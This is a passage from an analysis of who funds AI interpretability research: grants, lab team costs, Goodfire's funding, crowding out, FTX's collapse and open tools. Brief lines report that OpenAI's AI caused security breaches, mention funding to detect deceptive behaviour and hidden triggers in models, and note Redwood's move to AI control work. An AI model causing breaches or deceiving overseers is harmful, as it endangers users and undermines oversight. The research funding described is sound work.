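Redwood had received just over $21 million by early 2023, seven times the total in the table. The narrow count excludes all of it because none was labeled as interpretability funding.

Counting general grants in full would be just as misleading. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood now runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Redwood moved on from interpretability long ago, so none of that grant should count as interpretability funding.

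Only part of most general grants should count as interpretability funding, and nobody outside the organisation can know exactly how much. MATS received $6.2 million in 2024 and trains people in every branch of AI safety. If a quarter of its participants worked on interpretability, about $1.6 million of that should be counted.

Labels can also mislead because one funder may pay for similar work from several budgets. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, the product of a few hours' work, sorts Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants by subject. About two-thirds of the money in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks, which mostly measure what models can do, and funding for other work had fallen significantly. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker agreed with most of the analysis and explained that many of the grants came from a call for benchmarks. A commenter pointed out that Open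 Philanthropy also funds the training of technical researchers from a separate budget, which the analysis left out. So grants for interpretability research may have been low in 2024 even if funding to train interpretability researchers was not.

A bigger commitment followed the next year, when Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million in five months through its 2025 call for AI safety research. Seven of the call's 21 research areas came under model transparency. An even split across all 21 would have given those seven about $13 million. Open Philanthropy marked eight areas as favourites, only one of them among the seven, and an even split across the favourites alone would have given model transparency about $5 million. Either way, recipients would have spent the money over several years, since a typical project was to last six months to two years.

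Schmidt Sciences was the next large philanthropic funder to invite proposals specifically on interpretability. Its pilot programme offers $300,000 to $1 million each to projects lasting one to three years, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, a notice on an effective altruism website. Applicants had until 26 May 2026 to propose ways of detecting deceptive behaviour in language models, making the models more truthful, or applying such methods to practical problems. Schmidt Sciences also offers computing, software engineers and credits for using commercial models, so its total support is worth more than the grants alone.

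The notice does not include an overall budget. Ten projects would cost between $3 million and $10 million in total. Annual spending could range from $1 million, if all ten were small and lasted three years, to $10 million, if all were large and lasted one year. Even $1 million a year would be more than Open Philanthropy's labelled grants have provided in most years.

### What the labs' teams cost

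The number of researchers is the best available starting point for estimating company spending. In April 2024, Anthropic estimated that there were about 50 full-time interpretability jobs worldwide. Its own team had 17 of them, which left about 33 at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, non-profits and universities. A middle guess is that Anthropic averaged 18 during the year and Google DeepMind and OpenAI had 12 between them, which leaves 15 people at non-profits and five at universities.

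There is little reason to add other large companies. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the whole field, lists interpretability teams at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI but not at Meta or xAI. Some people at Meta and xAI may still study model internals without calling it interpretability.

A researcher's cost to a company includes salary, shares, managers, office space and support staff. Redwood paid engineers $150,000 to $250,000 at a time when companies often paid more, so $700,000 per researcher, excluding computing, is a reasonable middle estimate for a frontier lab. The figure could be as low as $400,000 or as high as $1.2 million.

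Computing is harder to estimate. Some interpretability experiments run in an hour on one graphics processor, while others record a commercial model's activations on billions of words and then train autoencoders with millions of features. The cost also depends on how the company accounts for its processors. If they would otherwise stand idle, the extra cost is mostly electricity. If they would otherwise serve paying customers, the cost is the lost revenue. A range of $100,000 to $1.5 million per researcher allows for both cases, with a central estimate of $400,000.

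DeepMind's accounts provide a rough check on the cost of its interpretability team. According to Arb Research, they show spending of £1.3 billion in 2024, excluding much of the company's computing. Arb Research also estimates that safety staff make up less than 5 per cent of the workforce at every major lab it examined. If 3 per cent of DeepMind's spending went on safety and a fifth of that on interpretability, the team would have cost about £8 million, or $10 million. Nine researchers at $1.1 million each would cost about the same, though both guesses could be wrong in the same direction.

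### Goodfire and other start-ups

Goodfire has raised money three times. It raised $7 million in August 2024, two months after it was founded, according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research service. Menlo Ventures led a $50 million round in April 2025, and Anthropic also invested. B Capital then led a $150 million round at a valuation of $1.25 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) dates that round to 5 February 2026.

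In November 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, four times its February valuation. OpenAI's staff had spent the summer trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. During that time, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times about "a possible acquisition or partnership", and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. *OpenAI erwog laut Bericht den Kauf von Goodfire für über 5 Mrd* (Seyfferth, 2026) also relies on The Information, so the story has one source.

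Goodfire's $150 million has to last for years and cover more than research, so it does not show that investors gave interpretability 50 times the $2.9 million of labelled grants. If the money has to last three years, it pays for $50 million of spending a year, just as Bau's two-year grant of $1.1 million pays for about $550,000 a year. Goodfire also has to build a product, find customers and do work for them. If 60 per cent of its spending went on research, the round would provide about $30 million a year for interpretability, which is still a large sum but a fifth of the amount raised.

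The valuation is even less comparable with a grant, because Goodfire can't spend it. It is what the whole company would be worth at the price investors paid for part of it. Most of the $5 billion from a sale would have gone to Goodfire's shareholders, so interpretability research would have gained only if OpenAI had then given the team more than Goodfire could.

Goodfire had raised $57 million before its February 2026 round, so it can't have spent more than an average of about $38 million a year over the 18 months from August 2024, unless it also had money from customers or lenders. It probably spent much less, because start-ups try to raise money well before they run out. About $2 million for 2024 and $15 million for 2025 seem reasonable estimates for Goodfire and its smaller rivals together.

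Goodfire's rivals are much smaller. Contrary Research lists Tilde, which has raised $8 million to build tools for understanding and improving models; Reticular, which studies models of proteins; and Wisent, which had raised between £250,000 and £500,000 by August 2025. Eric Ho, now Goodfire's chief executive, argued in December 2023 that companies could grow faster than non-profits and bring money into AI safety from different backers. Goodfire's record so far supports his argument, although one of its backers, Anthropic, already funded its own interpretability research.

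### Adding up 2024

The table combines these figures for 2024, the year with the best evidence on how many people worked in the field. Amounts are in millions of dollars. The philanthropic total includes labelled grants, part of MATS's income, and the cost of researchers at non-profits such as Apollo Research. The labelled grants are spread over the time they were meant to last, and the figure is a range because some dates are missing.

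| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers at frontier labs | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| Pay and overheads for each | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Computing for each | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Frontier labs' spending | 12.5 | 33 | 108 |
| Start-ups' spending | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| **Companies and investors** | **13.5** | **35** | **113** |
| Labelled grants | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Interpretability's share of MATS's $6.2 million (10, 25 or 50 per cent) | 0.6 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
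| Researchers at non-profits | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Full cost of each | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Non-profits' spending | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| **Philanthropy** | **2.5** | **5.6** | **12.1** |

The low estimate for each side goes with the high estimate for the other, because both count people from the same group of about 50. If the frontier labs employed only 25 of them, up to 25 could have been at non-profits. If every other assumption also favours philanthropy, companies and investors would still have spent slightly more, at $13.5 million to philanthropy's $12.1 million. If every assumption favours companies, companies and investors would have spent $113 million and philanthropy $2.5 million.

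Neither extreme is likely, because each would require several errors in the same direction. The ratio is 6.3 to one with every assumption at its middle value, and changing one assumption at a time from there is more informative.

| Assumption changed | Ratio at the lower value | Ratio at the higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per company researcher: $0.1 million or $1.5 million | 4.6 | 12.1 |
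| Split of the 50 jobs: 25 at labs and 25 at non-profits, or 40 and 10 | 3.9 | 10.0 |
| Pay and overheads per company researcher: $0.4 million or $1.2 million | 4.6 | 8.9 |
| MATS's interpretability share: 10 or 50 per cent | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| Cost per non-profit researcher: $150,000 or $300,000 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Labelled grants: $0.4 million or $1.5 million | 7.0 | 5.7 |

Computing makes the biggest difference of these. A frontier lab could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing how many processor-hours its interpretability team used in a year, without revealing anyone's salary.

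The ratio depends even more on how philanthropic spending is defined. An accurate count of only the grants with "interpretability" in the title would make philanthropy look negligible. It would raise the ratio to 35 to one, because Open Philanthropy gave much of its money to organisations instead of projects.

Spending figures also exaggerate the difference in research effort. In the middle case the labs spend $1.1 million on each researcher and the non-profits $200,000, so a lead of about six to one in dollars is only two to one in people. Some of the extra money pays for work non-profits can't do, such as experiments on the largest models. Some of it only covers the higher pay needed to hire in a competitive market, and a non-profit that persuades someone to work for a third of that pay gets much the same research for less. The number of researchers is probably a better guide to whether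 philanthropists could have made advances of their own.

Published totals are a weak check on the middle estimate of about $41 million for 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Mechanistic Interpretability* gives three ranges for annual spending worldwide on a single page ($10–100 million, $50–100 million and $75–150 million) and doesn't show where any of them came from. The estimate falls within the first range and below the other two.

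Better-documented estimates cover AI safety as a whole. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who put spending on reducing AI risk in 2020 at $10 million to $50 million. The overview itself adds up spending by the main safety funds and the top AI companies, leaving out safety research aimed at other problems. That method would miss most of the older academic work on interpretability, which public money largely paid for.

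### Whether companies overtook philanthropy

The same approach gives rough totals for other years. Anthropic's team had about four members when Nanda arrived. It probably had about seven at the end of 2022, since it hired ten people in 2023 and had 17 in April 2024. By 2025 it had more than 25. The numbers for DeepMind and OpenAI are guesses, and the table uses the 2024 cost of $1.1 million per company researcher for every year.

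| Year | Researchers at frontier labs | Companies and investors | Philanthropy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7 | $8 million | Under $1 million | Over 8 |
| 2022 | 12 | $13 million | $5 million | 2.6 |
| 2023 | 22 | $24 million | $5 million | 5 |
| 2024 | 30 | $35 million | $6 million | 6 |
| 2025 | 45 | $65 million | $13 million | 5 |

Redwood accounts for most of the philanthropic money in 2022. It had about $5 million a year for its own work, and two-thirds of that may have gone to interpretability. The rest of the 2022 total is a share of the $14.5 million that Open Philanthropy gave to deep learning projects in April 2022, plus some small grants. The figure for 2025 assumes that MATS spent a quarter of its much larger income on interpretability and that recipients of the 2025 call had spent only about $3 million by the end of the year. The 2025 figure would be too high if MATS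 saved much of its income for later.

The company figure for 2025 may be too low. Arb Research estimated that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers were reverse-engineering networks that year, and 50 to 100 were working on sparse autoencoders and related methods. Many people do both, so the two estimates can't simply be added, and they include academics. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each topic and says it isn't an expert in most of them. Still, its estimates are some evidence that the field grew a good deal after Anthropic counted 50 jobs, and some of that growth was probably at companies.

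On these figures, companies outspent philanthropy from the start. Google was paying for feature visualisation by 2017, and OpenAI for its vision circuits work by 2020, before Redwood existed. Philanthropy could plausibly have led only in 2022, when Redwood was at its most active and Anthropic's team was still small.

Whether companies or philanthropy spent more in 2022 depends on the cost per researcher and on how one treats Anthropic's first investors. Early interpretability research used small models, so $1.1 million per researcher is probably too much for that year. At $500,000 each, the labs' 12 researchers would have cost $6 million. If a fifth of Anthropic's spending was also in effect a gift from donors who had overpaid for their shares, $0.6 million would move from the companies' total to philanthropy's, putting philanthropy ahead by $5.6 million to $5.4 million. These figures are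 too uncertain to show which spent more. The companies' lead is much clearer from 2023, and by 2024 it almost disappears only if every assumption takes the value least favourable to them.

Philanthropy could catch up again, with money the companies made. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Most of that money would go to causes unrelated to AI, but 0.1% of it would be $40 million a year, about seven times what philanthropists spent on interpretability in 2024.

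## Whether philanthropic and company money displaced each other

Philanthropists and companies both spent more on interpretability in 2025 than in 2022. Each may have encouraged the other to spend, or both may have responded to the same promising results. Either might also have spent even more if the other had not funded the field, an effect economists call crowding out. Spending totals don't show which of these happened, because they don't show what either group would have done without the other.

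### What a grant adds when someone else would have paid

Suppose a foundation gives a project a grant G, and another funder would otherwise have covered a share f of it. The grant adds (1 − f)G to the project's funding and frees fG for the other funder to spend elsewhere. If G is $1 million and f is 0.6, those amounts are $400,000 and $600,000.

The value of the grant then depends on where the $600,000 goes. If v is the value of a dollar in its next use, compared with a dollar spent on the project, then

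total value = (1 − f)G + vfG

| Next use of the freed $600,000 | v | Total value of the $1 million grant |
|---|---|---|
| Something better than the project | 1.5 | $1.3 million |
| Something equally good | 1 | $1 million |
| Something half as good | 0.5 | $700,000 |
| Something of no value to the foundation | 0 | $400,000 |
| Something the foundation considers harmful | −0.5 | $100,000 |

Funging loses no value if the other funder has an equally good use for the money, as another AI safety foundation might. A frontier lab might spend the money on making its models more capable, and a donor who fears advanced AI could count that as a loss. A very rich donor might keep the money for decades, and then v depends on how good the last grants from the fortune will be.

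Some grantmakers estimate f explicitly. GiveWell, which recommends charities, mostly in global health, enters a best guess, such as 20 per cent, and a range for the chance that someone else would pay. GiveWell (2024) called this a major uncertainty in its analyses of its top charities, and recommended a grant for research into why other funders leave gaps. Such reasoning can also leave a project unfunded, if a foundation leaves it to a lab while the lab waits for the foundation.

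An early grant can also draw in money from others. In an example from GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018), a charity's $5,000 leads a government to add $5,000, and together they save 1,000 lives. The government's money would otherwise have saved 250, so the charity's contribution is 750 lives, at about $6.67 each. Similarly, suppose a $1 million grant shows that an interpretability method works, which leads a company to spend $2 million on it. If the company would otherwise have spent that $2 million on safety work half as valuable, the grant has achieved as much as $2 million spent directly on the method. If the other work would have been just as valuable, drawing in the company's money achieved nothing extra.

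Goodfire's adoption of parameter decomposition from Apollo Research is the clearest case of this in interpretability. But Goodfire had raised its money for interpretability in general and would probably have spent it on another method, so the gain is only the difference between the two methods. Leap Labs is a weaker case. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Jessica Rumbelow seed money for an organisation that would automate interpretability and eventually fund its research through commercial work. AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Jessica Rumbelow* lists the founding of Leap Labs as the outcome. At least some of Leap Labs' other support was also philanthropic, since Open Philanthropy gave it a grant.

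### What economists have measured

The best studies of crowding out come from other fields, and their findings conflict. Andreoni and Payne, in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising*, used data on more than 8,000 charities and found that government grants crowded out donations by about 72 per cent. The charities had put less effort into asking for money, while most donors had not reacted to the grants themselves.

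Andreoni, Payne and Smith (2014) reached a different answer for Britain in *Do grants to charities crowd out other income*. They studied 5,071 applications for National Lottery grants between 2002 and early 2006, of which about 61 per cent succeeded, and compared how the incomes of winners and losers changed afterwards. They also compared cases where a committee funded one charity and rejected another that had scored as well or better, probably because of chance or politics. Winners' total income rose by just over 20 per cent relative to losers', so the grants did not completely crowd out other income.

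The effect varied with a charity's size. For charities with annual incomes of £10,000 to £100,000, each pound of grant money added almost exactly £1 to total income over five years. For those with £100,000 to £1 million, it added £1.64, or £1.11 in the close cases, but neither figure is statistically distinguishable from £1. Charities with more than £1 million showed no clear effect, partly because the grants were small compared with their other income.

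A university laboratory or a new research group resembles the smaller British charities, which usually wanted the money for a distinct new project. Redwood, with millions of dollars a year, was closer in size to the larger charities, for which the study provides little evidence. The American result is still a useful warning for any group that wins one big grant and stops looking for others. However, interpretability groups mostly raise money from a few well-informed funders, who don't need a lottery committee's or government's decision to judge which groups are good.

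Unlike those two studies, *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) looked at what companies do, using American medical research from 1980 to 2012. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, scores applications and funds the best until the money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are much alike, so a research area with more of them just above it gets extra money largely by chance. The study compared this extra money with later patents by drug and biotechnology companies. To capture any crowding out of company research, it counted all company patents in related areas, including those that didn't build directly on NIH research.

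An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more company patents, or about one for every two or three grants. Half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. This is strong evidence that outside money can increase what companies produce, but it doesn't show that companies spent more. A company that learns from free research might get more patents from a smaller budget.

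Interpretability can produce such benefits in a similar way, because companies read published work and hire the people who did it. But patents are a poor measure of progress in a field whose results mostly appear as papers and blog posts. There is also no large set of comparable research areas in which some received funding by chance and others didn't. The nearest substitutes are a few occasions when a funder suddenly withdrew or changed its plans.

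### The collapse of FTX

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and its Future Fund stopped paying grants. The bankruptcy had nothing to do with the quality of anyone's research, so it is a fairly good test of whether philanthropic and company money displaced each other. Fortune (2022) reported that recipients of Sam Bankman-Fried's money in fields from biotechnology to journalism were suddenly looking for other funding.

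Before it collapsed, FTX and its associates had given or promised more than $530 million to AI organisations, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*. Anthropic had received $500 million of this as an investment, and its interpretability team kept growing afterwards. FTX's Future Fund had earmarked $30 million for AI safety, so the collapse mainly threatened groups that depended on grants.

Redwood is the only interpretability group known to have lost a large sum, the $6.6 million it never received. The Future Fund had made public more than 100 grants and investments by July 2022, and none mentioned interpretability. The closest was $50,000 in prizes for detecting hidden triggers in neural networks. The public list omits Redwood's grant, so it could omit other interpretability grants too. The fund also supported courses and research stipends that might have led people into the field.

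Other philanthropists replaced some of the money. Open Philanthropy paused most of its grants aimed at the long-term future, which included AI safety, but kept its existing commitments and protected its core grantees from serious disruption. It then invited applications from people affected by FTX's collapse, but warned that its standards had risen and that it might reject a sizeable share of applicants. It eventually gave $753,162 to help individual FTX grantees change careers, on top of grants to organisations.

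Bastian Stern, who worked at Open Philanthropy, told other large donors that they could contribute to this joint effort, "effectively funging us", or ask to see particular kinds of applications and fund those themselves. A donor who put $200,000 into the joint effort would mostly have saved Open Philanthropy that amount. Open Philanthropy's rescues could also displace other grants, because with higher standards and limited money, saving an FTX grantee could mean rejecting someone who had never dealt with FTX.

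The Long-Term Future Fund also continued to make grants. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023. Most of that period came before FTX collapsed, so the total doesn't show how much the fund did to fill the gap FTX left. But the fund and Open Philanthropy both supported the work on sparse autoencoders by Cunningham and colleagues, which came out ten months after the collapse.

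Redwood stopped its interpretability research, but probably not because it lost FTX's money. Its leaders lost faith in the research in December 2022, only weeks after FTX's promise became worthless, but they blame disappointing results, and Redwood had received a large grant from Open Philanthropy that August. The loss may still have made them less willing to expand. Open Philanthropy later gave Redwood another $5.3 million. If that replaced the FTX grant, f was about 0.8, but if Redwood would have received it anyway, nobody replaced the FTX money.

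### Two companies change course

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team worked on interpretability, among other things. In May 2024 its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike complained publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power, and joined Anthropic.

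OpenAI published its autoencoder for GPT-4 the next month, with Sutskever and Leike among the authors, but the team had already done that work. Later research is better evidence that interpretability survived at OpenAI. In November 2025 Leo Gao, who had co-written the GPT-4 paper, and others at OpenAI described language models trained with most of their weights set to zero, which made the circuits easier to trace. Some of the team's expertise had therefore stayed at OpenAI, though some had moved to a competitor. By late 2026, OpenAI was also bringing in Goodfire to analyse its models, so it evidently wanted more help than its own staff could give.

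Google DeepMind's change was less disruptive. In March 2025 its interpretability team announced that it would put less effort into sparse autoencoders after disappointing results in practical tests. The researchers kept their jobs and moved to other interpretability problems. The team still released new autoencoders for Google's open-weight models that December, and Anthropic continued to use the method.

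Philanthropists made no obvious attempt to fill the gap. When DeepMind made its announcement, Open Philanthropy was already asking for new ways of finding features, with a focus on "diversifying beyond sparse autoencoders". The two large funders turned away from the same method at about the same time, probably because both had seen its weaknesses. Their budgets alone could make it look as if one had followed the other.

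In these cases, help tended to come from the same kind of funder as the original. Philanthropists rescued some of FTX's grantees, and Anthropic hired a leader whom OpenAI had lost. There is no sign that a company took over an interpretability grant that had lost its funder, or that a foundation paid to continue work that OpenAI or DeepMind had cut back. Three cases are too few to estimate f, but they suggest that it was higher between two foundations or two companies than between a foundation and a company.

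### Competition for the same people

Funders can also displace each other by hiring, since a researcher can usually take only one full-time job. Pay varies widely. The MATS stipend of $1,250 a week comes to $65,000 a year. The Future Fund gave one person $50,000 for six months of AI safety research and another $37,500 for three months, equivalent to $100,000 and $150,000 a year. Redwood paid its engineers up to $250,000. A frontier lab probably spends around $700,000 a year on each interpretability researcher, including shares and overheads.

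When experienced researchers are scarce, extra money may only move them between employers and raise their pay. If a foundation pays a non-profit to hire two researchers from a lab, and the lab replaces them with two from a university, the field gains nobody unless the university brings in newcomers. The same is true when companies do the hiring. A grant for training newcomers is therefore more likely to add research than one that helps a non-profit compete for established researchers.

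Companies have hired many of the researchers whom grants once supported, including Neel Nanda, Sam Marks and Lee Sharkey. Their research mostly continued, often with more computing power and sometimes on models that outsiders can't examine. But their departure leaves non-profits and universities less able to train new researchers or check the companies' work. Some of the grant money may return to the donor. If Open Philanthropy reduced its grant for the university position because Marks moved to Anthropic, his move freed $44,010 for another project.

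Open Philanthropy expected this competition. In 2025 it told applicants that they could request money to start a university laboratory even if they might go into industry instead. Such an offer can keep someone in a university who would otherwise leave, but it can also go to someone who would have stayed, and it is hard to tell which from an application.

### Company grants, and what philanthropists say about overlap

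Company and philanthropic money overlap most directly when a company funds outsiders. In December 2023 OpenAI, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, announced $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants for research on subjects including interpretability. Universities, non-profits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for $150,000 fellowships. The programme was not much smaller than the $14.5 million that Open Philanthropy had given to deep learning projects in April 2022, and it was open to many of the same people.

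The funging formula applies here with the roles reversed, since a Fast Grant for a project that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have supported freed Open Philanthropy's money for something else. Schmidt's involvement makes the effect harder to calculate, because some of the money might have gone to AI safety anyway through his own philanthropy.

Company grants also depend on the company's plans. OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team five months after announcing the grant programme. When Open Philanthropy listed other sources of money for AI safety research in 2025, it named Schmidt Sciences, Britain's AI Security Institute and two non-profits, but no frontier lab. Companies have helped outsiders in other ways. Anthropic, for example, has invested in Goodfire and run a fellowship. But these tend to serve the company's own research or business as well.

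Open Philanthropy has said little publicly about avoiding work that labs would do anyway. Its 2021 *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* invited applications from people in universities, in industry or working independently, for up to $1 million over two years. Applicants had to describe their plans, the result they hoped for and how it would reduce the danger from AI, but not who else might fund the work. Open Philanthropy was particularly interested in scaling mechanistic interpretability to larger models, which companies later did with their own money.

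The 2025 call didn't make likely company funding a criterion either. Open Philanthropy admitted that it had favoured subjects its evaluators knew well. It came closest to avoiding crowded work when it said it wanted to look beyond sparse autoencoders, which it described as the most widely studied approach. Grantmakers may well discuss likely company funding in private, but outsiders have no figure like GiveWell's 20 per cent to check.

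### Did interpretability take too large a share?

Even if companies and philanthropists did not displace each other, interpretability might have displaced other AI safety research. In 2023, Charbel-Raphaël, who taught AI safety courses in France, argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that the field was attracting too many newcomers. At the end of that year's ARENA, an advanced training course, 14 of 16 research projects were about interpretability. Weekend research contests on interpretability drew about three times as many participants as contests on other subjects. He admitted that he had steered too many students towards interpretability himself.

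He thought many of them would do more good elsewhere, for example by testing models for dangerous abilities, finding ways to make models misbehave, or doing the technical work that regulators need. He was less sure that interpretability was over-represented among senior researchers, but he criticised DeepMind and OpenAI for working on it without explaining how it would reduce risk more than other work they could do.

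Some commenters replied that researchers aren't interchangeable, because people do their best work on problems that excite them. Interpretability suits people trained in machine learning, and experiments quickly show them whether an idea works, while more conceptual safety research can leave them unsure what problem they are solving. A good interpretability researcher who moved to a supposedly better subject might therefore do mediocre research or leave safety altogether. Charbel-Raphaël answered that money was limited, so funders still had to compare the value of an extra hour of interpretability with that of an hour of something else. Another defender of interpretability conceded that, on his figures, people were probably giving it too much weight.

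Both sides have a point, but the reply is least convincing for the people his figures describe, because newcomers on a training course have not yet specialised and what they choose depends partly on what the course teaches. In a later review of his post, Charbel-Raphaël wrote that sparse autoencoders and methods of steering models had made him more hopeful about interpretability, but that he stood by his priorities. He was pleased that ARENA and MATS had since broadened what they taught. Established researchers are probably harder to redirect, though Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood did switch from interpretability to controlling AI systems, and became better known for the later work.

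## Who pays for open tools, and who uses them

Newcomers on courses such as ARENA learn interpretability with free software, models and exercises. Companies are especially likely to underfund these, because whoever pays for a shared tool gets only a small part of the benefit.

### Why a useful tool can lack a payer

Maintaining an open tool can be what economists call a public goods problem. Suppose a tool costs $60,000 a year to maintain, and 500 research groups each gain $1,000 a year from it. The tool is worth $500,000 a year to the groups together, but no group has a reason to pay the whole cost unless its own gain is greater than that cost. Each group does better to wait for someone else to pay, and if they all wait, nobody maintains the tool.

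Companies sometimes pay for public goods. A frontier lab may build a tool for its own staff because the lab alone would gain more than $60,000 from it. Releasing the tool then takes little work beyond tidying the code and answering questions, and can bring recruits, publicity and improvements from outsiders. The case for philanthropy is therefore strongest for things that labs don't need, such as beginners' exercises, and for upkeep, which seldom brings recognition.

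### TransformerLens and its upkeep

Ordinary software for running a language model discards most activations after using them. TransformerLens, a free Python library, saves them and lets researchers change them while the model runs. Neel Nanda wrote it in 2022 after leaving Anthropic. In his note on TransformerLens, he writes that outside the company he found good software for using and training models but "very little to dig into their internals". He modelled its main features on Garcon, a tool Anthropic had built for its own staff. Anthropic had therefore paid for the design, but a version that outsiders could use needed another funder. Open Philanthropy's $70,000 grant for Nanda's independent research probably covered some of his time.

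Researchers soon built on the library. The grokking study used it, and Arthur Conmy and others used it in their method for finding circuits automatically. By 2025 more than 500 public code projects depended on it, including some from Meta, Redwood and Apollo, according to a supporter on Manifund, a website where donors fund small projects.

Keeping TransformerLens current was harder, because someone had to rewrite each new model design inside the library, and it fell behind. In 2025 Bryce Meyer, who maintained it, proposed wrapping the original model instead and asked for $10,000 for two months' work. Nanda funded this and disclosed that he had created the library and that his own projects would benefit. Further money paid for full-time development until the end of the year, and then Meyer stepped back. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, describes taking over in February 2026 and releasing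 the new version in April. The new version supports 48 model designs, up from roughly two dozen, and about 9,000 models.

Meyer's rate comes to $60,000 a year, about a twentieth of the estimated cost of one researcher at a frontier lab. There is no sign that Meta or any other company whose staff used the library helped to pay, which fits the public-goods argument. But the need for donations may shrink. Larson mentions no funder, so volunteers may be able to do some of the work. Larson is also building a tool that uses Claude to write the code for each new model design.

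### Neuronpedia and SAELens

Neuronpedia is a free website for exploring what is inside AI models. A visitor can look up a feature, read the passages that activate it most, and strengthen or weaken it to see how the model's answers change. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) traces the site to summer 2023, when it covered only the neurons of GPT-2 small and relied on data and code from OpenAI. For a while it was a game in which players wrote more than 10,000 explanations of neurons, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, dropped the game and rebuilt the site for researchers.

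Lin did this on very little money. An early grant lasted three months, and Lin paid for servers personally. In Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, Lin reports working more than 70 hours a week and doing every job from programming to looking for grants. Neuronpedia now lists Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and Anthropic among its backers.

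SAELens, a library for training and studying sparse autoencoders, belongs to Decode Research, the small organisation that also runs Neuronpedia (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*). When Curt Tigges, Decode's research lead, left, a donor on Manifund filled the gap by paying for David Chanin to work on the library. Tigges later led a study of neurons in a language model at the company Goodfire, which thus gained a researcher from a project that depended on grants.

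Download counts suggest that SAELens is in regular use, but they are a poor measure of how many people use it. Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "sparse-autoencoders" keyword* lists 16,800 downloads in a month in spring 2025. DepScope's *sae-lens* gives a later figure of 18,241 in a week, nearly five times the earlier rate. DepScope's *transformer-lens* lists 19,350 weekly downloads of TransformerLens in April 2026. The SAELens and TransformerLens totals overlap because installing SAELens also installs TransformerLens. If every SAELens download also led to a TransformerLens download, only about 1,100 of TransformerLens's weekly downloads came from elsewhere.

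The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* rightly warns against trusting download counts, since automated tests inflate them and installs from copies already saved on a computer aren't counted. A rival library, dictionary-learning, had 253 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub when SAELens had 313, but only 194 downloads that month, probably because its users copied the code directly.

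Neuronpedia's contributors are better evidence of its standing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba, Goodfire, and groups at Stanford and Shanghai's Fudan University have released features or demonstrations there.

### An analysis that a student can run

Anthropic's example, in which a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, also works on Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) shows how to test it on Neuronpedia, where a student can repeat the analysis in six steps.

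1. Load the model. On Neuronpedia this means choosing Gemma 2 2B from a menu. With TransformerLens, loading a model takes one line of code.
2. Enter "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and check that the model continues with "Austin".
3. Generate an attribution graph, which shows the features that contributed to the answer and the earlier features that activated them. The free library circuit-tracer does this using transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate what one layer does to its input.
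4. Group features with similar meanings and propose a route through them, here from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "capital" to "Austin".
5. Suppress one group and run the prompt again.
6. Compare the model's scores for the possible answers before and after.

When Lin suppressed the "Texas" group, the model answered "Albany", the capital of New York. Suppressing the "capital" group changed the answer to "Texas", and adding a feature for California changed it to "Sacramento".

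To measure the effect, the student can subtract the score for "Albany" from the score for "Austin" before and after suppressing "Texas". If the difference falls from 4 to −1, the effect is 5, and the odds have moved from about 55 to 1 in favour of "Austin" to nearly 3 to 1 against. The student should then suppress some unrelated features just as strongly, because any large disturbance can change an answer. Lin calls the results "pretty strong evidence" for the proposed route, but not proof.

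The student pays nothing for any of this. Google trained the model and the transcoders, and donors help fund the website. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library during a fellowship that Anthropic runs for outside researchers, with Anthropic staff as mentors, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Decode built the version on Neuronpedia.

People outside Anthropic have since helped maintain the tool. Hanna and Chanin worked on a later release with Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman, a developer of NNsight, another library for examining models. That release works with almost any open-weight language model once the user writes a short guide to the model's parts. EleutherAI independently wrote its own library for attribution graphs, and Goodfire built a private version. Outsiders would therefore probably have had such a tool even if Anthropic had released only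 its papers.

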